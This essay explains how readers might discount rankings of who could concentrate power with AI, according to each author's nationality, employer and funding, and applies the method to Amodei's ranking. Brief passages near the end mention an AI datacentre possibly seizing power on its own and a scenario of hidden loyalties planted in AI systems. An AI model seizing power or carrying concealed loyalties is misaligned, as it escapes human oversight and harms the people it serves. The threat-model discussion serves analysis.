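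A journal's location does not reliably show its authors' nationality. Triolo is an American consultant, so his article in The Cairo Review is not evidence of what Egyptians think.

### American authors

Nobody needs a US official's approval to publish a book saying that the US government could use AI against its own citizens. The pressure on American authors comes mostly through their careers.

Security clearances are one example. Former CIA officers must submit anything they write about intelligence for review before publishing it. The reviewers are supposed to remove secrets, not opinions, but many defence and intelligence jobs require a clearance, so an analyst has a lot to lose by upsetting the agencies that grant clearances. Clearances also give analysts access to secrets, probably mostly about foreign governments. An analyst could sincerely come to fear China more after reading detailed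 reports about Chinese plans and nothing comparable about American ones.

Government grants have recently become a more obvious source of pressure. In 2025 the Trump administration ended or froze thousands of research grants, mostly at top universities, and used funding to influence how universities hire and govern themselves. The Academic Freedom Index scores American universities 1.7 out of 4 for independence from outside interference, down from 3.3 in 2019. The United States is now in the bottom 40% of countries for academic freedom, in the same band as Singapore. The scores come from scholars, who have an interest in condemning attacks on universities. Courts have reversed some of the cuts, and a university that loses a grant is still free to publish. But an American academic who depends on federal money now has more reason than in 2019 to avoid criticising the government.

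The habit of writing "we" for the US government is harder to notice. In a 2024 essay that Triolo quotes, Amodei proposes that democracies use their lead in AI to gain military superiority and writes of "isolating our worst adversaries". An author who writes this way has already decided that the government is on their side, and may forget to ask what it would do with that superiority at home. The habit doesn't always stop an author from asking, since Amodei did so in 2026, when he ranked democracies second. TC260 also writes "we" when it promises to make every effort to keep AI safe, but unlike Amodei, it speaks for a state body.

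### Authors who break the pattern

Several authors don't favour their own country. Triolo criticises Washington and the American labs far more than Beijing, although he worries more about war than about a seizure of power. The AI Now Institute, which is American, ranks American companies first among those likely to concentrate power with AI.

Not all foreign authors rank American companies first among those likely to concentrate power with AI. Fergus Ryan, of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, studies how the Chinese Communist Party uses censorship and propaganda, and discusses the party's use of AI in IPS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). Australia's defence department helps to fund his institute, so his employer may explain his focus better than his nationality does.

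### Nationality, language and employer together

Researchers often cannot tell which part of an author's position affects whom the author names. A Chinese professor at a public university in China is a citizen of China, is employed by the state, is subject to its censors, and probably reads mostly Chinese sources. An American at a private university differs in all of these ways, so comparing the two cannot separate their effects. A Chinese professor working in California would be a better comparison, but emigrants are an unusual group, and some still have relatives in China to worry about.

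In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang report on interviews with 20 regular users of AI tools in Shanghai in early 2025. Seventeen of them strongly preferred Chinese tools. One called Chinese AI "ours". An office worker thought foreign AI didn't understand Chinese society, and said that if her data leaked to the United States, she wouldn't know whom to call. Her preference therefore combined language, national feeling and a practical concern about legal protection. A European customer of an American company might share the legal concern.

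A graduate student in the same study used the Chinese model DeepSeek because she feared that ChatGPT would pass her data to the US government. But when she wanted to complain about her university, she used ChatGPT so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. Her answer to a survey question about which country's AI she trusted would therefore have depended on what she planned to use it for.

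## How far to discount a ranking for its author's position

Readers can trust what an author writes about some power concentrators and discount what the same author writes about others, as the graduate student in Shanghai did with her chatbots. Even this selective discounting faces an old objection.

### Arguments and testimony

Rejecting a claim because of its source is known as the genetic fallacy, or as a circumstantial ad hominem when the reason is the speaker's job or interests. If an argument's premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, the conclusion is true no matter who wrote it or who paid them. For example, if Amodei cites the number of cameras in Xinjiang, his shares in Anthropic don't affect whether that number is correct.

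Readers can't check every claim in a ranking. They have to take some on the author's word, and for those claims the author's reliability is part of the evidence.

Suppose an author writes that Chinese police use facial recognition in Xinjiang, that AI labs have good internal safeguards, and that the Chinese Communist Party is therefore the greater danger. A reader can check the claim about Xinjiang against the work of journalists and scholars who have no connection to the author. The reader mostly has to take the author's word for the claim about safeguards, because outsiders have few other people to ask. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* points out that scientists at technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish.

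The conclusion after "therefore" depends on a choice of weights, which readers can replace with their own, and on a forecast. The author gives reasons for the forecast, but it is also partly testimony, because readers have to trust the author's sense of how strong those reasons are.

A set of arguments may mislead readers even if they can check each one. A lawyer can call only honest witnesses and still leave a jury with the wrong impression. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes that a sensible juror may discount an expert because a lawyer picked them, without thinking the expert is biased. An author with a stake in the answer will probably look harder for arguments on one side, so readers can learn something from the author's position about the arguments they haven't seen.

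Medical research suggests that a ranking's weights and forecasts deserve a larger discount than the public facts it reports. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 years of reviews comparing industry-sponsored studies with others. In observational studies, where researchers have many choices about whom to compare and how, the odds of a statistically significant result were 22.4 times higher with industry sponsorship. The difference was much smaller in randomised trials, which leave fewer choices. A ranking's author has even more freedom than an observational researcher when choosing weights and making forecasts, but much less when reporting a public fact.

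### When the cause of a belief counts against it

Philosophers have a related debate about *irrelevant influences*, which are causes of a belief that have no bearing on whether it is true. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with an example of a relevant cause. He believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and that memory is a good reason for the belief. Similarly, if someone tells a lab employee "you only think labs are safe because you work at one", working there could have given the employee a good reason to think so, such as having seen the safeguards.

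Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses a more troubling case. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard, more or less on a whim. He later realised that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction in the philosophy of language that Harvard students tended to reject, although both groups knew the same arguments. He accepted it, and suspected he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

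One response, which Vavova attributes to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that Cohen could look at his evidence, find it good, and count himself lucky to have studied in the right place. Vavova rejects this with a thought experiment in which someone sees data suggesting that pet therapy helps elderly patients and finds it convincing. The experimenters then reveal that half the participants had watched a video with subliminal messages that pushed them towards that conclusion. It would be absurd for this person to answer that pet therapy obviously works, so they must have been in the half that didn't see the messages.

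Vavova concludes that people should lower their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. A lab employee therefore can't dismiss the worry about bias by saying that the labs really are safe and that working at one was a lucky way to find out. The employee could point to other evidence, such as an outside audit.

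White thinks the worry comes down to disagreement, so Cohen should be bothered that equally capable people think otherwise. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everyone into agreeing, their beliefs would be no more reliable. If White is right, readers of a ranking should mainly ask who disagrees with it and how much those people know. Vavova's view seems more plausible, and it implies that readers should also ask about the authors' positions when nobody disagrees, which could happen if one group of donors funds the whole field.

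The same requirement of independence applies to critics of the labs. Someone might reason that because the labs are obviously dangerous, employees who deny it must be biased by their salaries. Ballantyne calls this pattern "dogmatic dismissal" and points out that it would let anyone ignore anyone, including people who know far more than they do.

Ballantyne prefers a test that doesn't assume the answer, and illustrates it with an example from the philosopher David Christensen. After a school music contest, Aksel's father says that Aksel played better than Kirsten. A listener who thought Kirsten was better can discount his opinion because fathers are generally poor judges of their own children. The listener would have less reason to do so if the father were a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism. A discount is reasonable, then, if a factor tends to bias people on this kind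 of question, applies to this author, and isn't offset by anything else known about the author.

It is uncertain whether lab employment or nationality meets the first condition when the question is who will concentrate power with AI. The best evidence that money and loyalty make experts biased comes from drug trials and forensic psychology, so readers have to assume that AI policy is similar. That assumption seems fair, but it is a better reason to discount an author's ranking moderately than to ignore the author.

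### What a position can teach an author

Standpoint theory, which grew out of feminist philosophy in the 1970s and 1980s, gives a reason to trust some authors more because of their position. Sandra Harding, one of its main proponents, argued that people with little power often have to understand those above them as well as themselves, so research that starts from their lives can reveal what comfortable researchers miss. Donna Haraway argued that everyone sees the world from a particular position, and that an account is more objective if its author acknowledges that position.

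The main objection to standpoint theory is that people in the same position disagree, so it isn't clear whose view counts as the group's standpoint. The theory also holds that no position is neutral, which makes it hard to explain how anyone could know that some positions are better than others. Harding answered that a position gives people only an opportunity, and they still have to work out an accurate view through study and argument. Haraway likewise warned against treating the views of the powerless as beyond criticism.

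Even with these limits, the theory is a useful correction for readers who treat every connection as a source of bias. A Uyghur exile who has lived under police surveillance in Xinjiang knows things about it that an analyst in Washington can't learn from satellite photographs. A reader who discounted the exile's account because the exile has a stake in the subject would lose some of the best evidence available.

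A ranking compares several actors, but hardly anyone has been subject to the power of several of them. An exile's experience of the Chinese government is strong evidence about how it treats people it distrusts, but very little evidence about whether the head of an AI lab could take over a country. It therefore supports including the Chinese Communist Party on the list more than it supports ranking the party first.

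Under standpoint theory, chief executives and generals get no special credit, because they have plenty of power. They may still deserve credit for their access to information that others lack. Readers can give weight to what an author knows from lacking power, or from having such access, without accepting the author's whole ranking.

*Not So Irrelevant*, an article in the philosophy journal Dialogue, notes that social identity may influence people's political and moral beliefs more than almost any of their other beliefs. If rationality required people to abandon every belief influenced in this way, they would have to give up most of their political opinions, including their opinions about who is biased.

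### A calculation with invented numbers

Readers can use the likelihood ratio to turn a suspicion about an author into a numerical discount. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that China is the most worrying power concentrator. An analyst whose employer pays for research on China then publishes a ranking with China first. The reader guesses there was a 95% chance that the analyst would put China first if China is the most worrying, and an 80% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19.

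To apply the ratio, the reader converts 40% into odds of 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. Multiplying these by 1.19 gives odds of 0.79, which convert back to a probability of 0.79 ÷ 1.79, or 44%.

An author with no stake in the answer might name China with probability 0.80 if China is the right answer and 0.20 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so when this author names China, the odds that China is the right answer rise from 0.67 to 2.67, and the probability rises from 40% to 73%. The table also gives the results if either author names someone else.

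| Author | Named first | Probability if China is the most worrying | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China analyst | China | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 44% |
| Author with no stake | China | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 73% |
| China analyst | Someone else | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 14% |
| Author with no stake | Someone else | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 14% |

Because the analyst's job makes China the expected answer, an analyst who names China gives the reader almost no evidence. With these numbers, an analyst who names someone else should change the reader's view exactly as much as an author with no stake would, and a reader who ignores the analyst altogether loses that evidence.

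The discount depends mostly on how likely the author would be to name China even if it weren't the most worrying. If the reader lowers that probability from 0.80 to 0.60, they should be 51% confident that China is the most worrying after seeing the analyst's ranking. At 0.40, they should be 61% confident. An author's record can help the reader estimate the probability. Someone who has named China first for 15 years, through very different events, would probably have done so again this year regardless, so the probability should be higher for them than for someone who has changed their mind before.

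### Why a discounted source doesn't point the other way

A biased source is almost never evidence against its own claim, though readers sometimes treat it that way. If an analyst is even slightly more likely to name China when that is right than when it is wrong, the likelihood ratio is above 1, and the reader should move towards China, if only slightly. If the analyst's salary would make them name China either way, the ratio is 1, and the reader should not move at all.

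The ratio falls below 1 only for an author who is more likely to name China when it isn't the main danger, and very few analysts are in that position. A government secretly planning to seize power at home might behave like this, because it would have more reason than an innocent government to talk about foreign threats. If its spokesman would name China with probability 0.60 when China is the main danger and 0.80 when it isn't, a reader who put the probability that China is the main danger at 40% should lower it to 33% after the spokesman names China.

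A reader may also need to reverse most of an earlier change in their estimate. Someone who took the analyst for an independent scholar would have moved from 40% to 73%, and should drop to 44% on learning who pays the analyst, which is still slightly above where they started.

Weak arguments from a strong advocate can count against a claim, though more because of the arguments than the money. If a well-funded institute spends five years looking for proof that China plans to conquer its neighbours with AI and finds only a few vague speeches, better proof probably doesn't exist.

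### Authors who share a funder

Five analysts who all name China first seem more convincing than one. If each ranking has a likelihood ratio of 1.19 and the rankings are independent, the reader can multiply the ratios to get about 2.4, which raises the probability that China is the most worrying from 40% to 61%. The rankings are independent if one analyst's ranking would give no further clue to another's once the reader knew whether China was the most worrying.

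Analysts who share a funder often fail this condition. If a funder picked the five analysts because they already ranked China first, their agreement reflects the funder's choice, and their five rankings provide little more evidence than one. The reader's estimate should then stay near 44%. The same is true of five critics of AI labs who depend on one foundation that opposes corporate power.

The correction applies to the analysts' opinions, not to arguments that readers can check. Readers learn five things from the five analysts if each gives a different sound argument, but only one if they all cite the same report.

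Agreement between authors with conflicting interests deserves more weight. Anthropic and Jeffrey Ding, one of its sharpest critics on China, both regard Chinese AI surveillance as a serious concern. Their agreement would be hard to explain by a wish to sell AI or to embarrass the people selling it.

### Statements that cost less than they seem to

A statement against interest has a high likelihood ratio because people rarely make one without a good reason. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab's chief executive would name AI labs as the greatest danger with probability 0.30 if they were and 0.03 if they weren't. The likelihood ratio is 10, which raises a prior probability of 40% to 87%.

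Now suppose that the statement also earns the chief executive praise for honesty, which helps the lab to recruit staff and impress regulators. The lab gets these benefits whether or not the statement is true, so they raise both probabilities, perhaps to 0.40 and 0.20. The ratio falls to 2, and 40% rises only to 57%. It is disputed whether warnings about AI harm the labs at all, so a reader should probably choose a ratio between 2 and the earlier one.

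Candour does seem to increase trust in other fields. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites research in which managers who disclosed bad news about future earnings gained credibility, at least briefly. Cain also suggests that a patient might trust a doctor more after hearing that a drug's manufacturer funds the doctor's research, because the doctor seems open and well informed.

### How much readers discount in practice

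Barrios and colleagues asked economists and a sample of the American public to rate how far they believed the findings of various papers, then revealed a conflict of interest, such as a consulting fee, and asked again. Trust fell by 28% on average.

That fall understates the discount, because many readers suspect a conflict before they learn of one. If a third of papers have conflicts and those papers are worth 61% as much as the others, a paper of unknown status is worth about 87% as much as an independent one. Learning that it has a conflict lowers its value from 87% to 61%, a 30% drop. Barrios and colleagues used a more careful version of this reasoning to estimate that people treat a conflicted paper as worth 39% less than an independent one.

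In the invented example, an author with no stake would move the reader from 40% to 73%. With a 39% discount, the China analyst would move the reader to 60%. The analyst in the example moves the reader only to 44%, which is a discount of nearly 90%. Readers who pick numbers like 0.95 and 0.80 are therefore discounting much more heavily than the people in the survey. That may be right for someone whose whole job is to study one threat, but it is a lot to assume about everyone who has taken a grant.

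The kind of conflict mattered more than the amount of money. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee by 44%. Trust fell by 52% when a company supplied private data and kept the right to review the paper, and rose by 12% when the company gave up that right. By this standard, a ranking that relies on a lab's unpublished information and needs the lab's approval deserves a larger discount than one by an outsider who once accepted a fee from a lab.

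These figures show what readers believe about bias. Readers could be wrong, and they may not behave as they say they do. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, tested whether disclosure changed reviewers' scores at a medical journal, using 838 reviewers and 1,480 real manuscripts. A random half of the reviewers saw the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and gave the manuscripts an average of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from the rest. When authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, so the reviewers who saw the statements were if anything slightly more generous, although the difference could be due to chance.

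The reviewers thought conflicts were important and believed they could correct for them. But reading a study's methods isn't enough to remove the need for trust. The Cochrane review of drug trials found that sponsored studies passed most standard quality checks and still favoured the sponsor.

### What happens when authors disclose their interests

If readers don't adjust properly, disclosure may not protect them and could make the advice worse. The best-known evidence is an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), which Cain's dissertation describes in detail. In the experiment, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students acted as either advisors or estimators. The estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from a few feet away. The advisors could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and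 $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

Estimators in all three groups earned more for accurate guesses, and in one group the advisors did too. In the other two groups, advisors earned more the further the estimator's guess was above the true value. Estimators in one of these groups weren't told this, while in the other a note in large type under each suggestion disclosed it. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

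| Average result | Advisor gains from accuracy | Advisor gains from high guesses, secret | Advisor gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest raised the advisors' suggestions by $4. The estimators discounted those suggestions by only about $2.50 more than when the conflict was secret, so their guesses rose. Their errors grew and their pay fell, although the fall in pay just missed statistical significance.

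Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisors might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may feel less guilty because they have warned the other person. They may also exaggerate to compensate because they expect the other person to discount the advice.

Everyone tended to guess too low on the coin jars, so inflated advice could push a guess closer to the truth, which makes the harm to estimators less certain. The average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right. Errors still grew because individual guesses were more scattered, as one would expect if some estimators ignored the warning and others overreacted to it.

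A second experiment, in which 261 people estimated house prices, avoided this problem because the advisors' own estimates were fairly accurate (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, 2011). On average, advisors who gained from accuracy suggested about $205,000, those with an undisclosed conflict of interest $236,000 and those who disclosed one $255,000. Sunita Sah later repeated the experiment and again found that advice was more biased with disclosure, but, like the original researchers, she found little or no sign that disclosure made the estimates less accurate. When she combined both studies, the people receiving advice did earn less with disclosure.

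Other experiments had different results. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review experiments in which disclosure reduced bias because advisors had reputations to protect, because the people they advised could punish them, or because professional norms put clients first. But Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisors in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse.

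Cain and Banker argue that the favourable experiments made dishonesty too easy to detect. Advisors knew the true value lay within a narrow range, so anyone who suggested a number outside it was plainly lying. Real advisors can usually claim, often sincerely, that they believed what they said. Cain is defending his own earlier experiments, and he and Banker declare no conflicts of interest. Barrios and colleagues would count a scholar's attachment to past findings as a conflict, though the people they surveyed discounted work for it by only 13%. Cain's attachment matters little here because readers can check the argument against the designs of the experiments.

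The argument applies very well to rankings of who is likely to concentrate power with AI. Nobody can prove that an author who puts China or the labs first is lying, and it may be many years before events show who was right. Authors therefore face little of the feedback or punishment that made disclosure work in the experiments with favourable results.

Unlike the advisors in the coin-jar experiments, few authors earn more each time they persuade a reader, and most also care about their reputation for good judgement. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a "burden of disclosure", in which people trust an advisor less after the advisor discloses a conflict of interest but feel more pressure to follow the advice. Cain and Banker note that this pressure weakens when people can quietly ignore the advice, as someone reading an essay at home can. The pressure might be stronger for a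 junior researcher whose funder wrote the essay.

When an author admits a conflict of interest, readers should use the admission to decide how much to discount the ranking, and should not trust the author more for making it. Amodei's remark that it is awkward for him to list AI companies is a reason to examine that part of his list closely.

### A procedure for readers

Leslie John, who led the study of reviewers, told Carnegie Mellon University that journals give reviewers no explicit guidance on how to correct for a conflict. Readers of rankings have no guidance either. The following steps put the corrections above in a usable order:

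1. List the author's interests, and write down which ranking each one predicts, if possible before reading the author's list.
2. Find the question the author is answering and the criteria.
3. Change the weights and see which parts of the order survive.
4. Check the facts, and mark the claims that rest on the author's word.
5. Look for candidates, criteria and evidence that are missing.
6. Do the same for an author whose ranking seems right.

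Nobody has tested whether these steps make readers more accurate. In Otzipka and Volbert's experiment, a structured method for weighing evidence made no significant difference to the psychologists who used it, so these steps may not help either. Writing them down at least lets someone else find any mistakes.

### The procedure applied to Amodei's ranking

Amodei's list, which ranks the Chinese Communist Party first and AI companies last, is a good test case because he states his criteria.

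He runs an AI lab and owns shares in it, he is American, and when he wrote, his company was competing with Chinese labs and supplying the US government. From these facts, one would expect him to rank the Chinese government high and both AI companies and the US government low. The first two predictions are correct, but the third is wrong because the United States is among the democracies, which he ranks second. This test is less fair than it should be, because anyone who already knows the list can't make the predictions blind.

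Even listing the interests of less prominent authors can be difficult. Casper and colleagues cite research which found that a large majority of computer science academics had at some time worked for or received money from a large technology company. A university address on a title page doesn't show these ties.

Amodei asks who could use AI to wield or seize power, and he judges four candidates by their access to AI, political power and history of repression. The order of five of the six possible pairs depends on how much each criterion counts. But the Chinese Communist Party seems to rank above the other non-democratic governments with datacentres whatever the weights, because it has better access to AI and matches or exceeds most of them on power and repression.

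Readers don't have to trust Amodei to accept many of his facts about China, because his critics agree that the Chinese government uses AI for surveillance. His claim that companies lack what they would need to seize power depends much more on his own judgement. It also fits badly with his view that a datacentre full of AI systems might seize power on its own.

The main criterion missing from Amodei's three is the ability to act unnoticed, although he does mention that a company's preparations would look suspicious. Forethought's scenario, in which a lab's head hides loyalties inside AI systems, depends on that ability. Adding it as a fourth criterion would probably move AI companies up his list.

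A reader can now discount different parts of the ranking by different amounts. Suppose the reader starts at 40% on each of three claims and uses these invented probabilities for what still rests on Amodei's word:

| Claim | Probability he makes it if it is right | Probability if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese Communist Party is the most worrying | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 50% |
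| AI companies are the least worrying of the four | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 44% |
| Democracies competitive in AI are a serious danger | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 63% |

Other readers will choose other numbers, but the order of the three ratios is easier to defend than their sizes. The claim about companies suits Amodei's employer most directly, so it gets the largest discount. The claim about democracies gets the smallest because it could have annoyed an important customer, and Anthropic did fall out with that customer a month later.

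Readers are most likely to skip the last step. Barrios and colleagues found that economists who specialise in competition between firms were more forgiving than financial economists of an antitrust paper by an expert witness in a similar case, and less forgiving of a paper on a trading strategy by a financial consultant. All of them had doctorates in economics, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the difference very well. The researchers suspect that people see bias more easily in strangers than in close colleagues.

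A reader who distrusts AI companies could apply the steps to the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*. The institute campaigns against corporate power, so a reader would expect it to rank large technology companies first, and it does. Its criteria leave out armies, police and prisons. Including them would move governments up its list, just as including secrecy would move companies up Amodei's. A reader who noticed the gap in Amodei's criteria but not the one in the institute's should reconsider how far they discounted each ranking.
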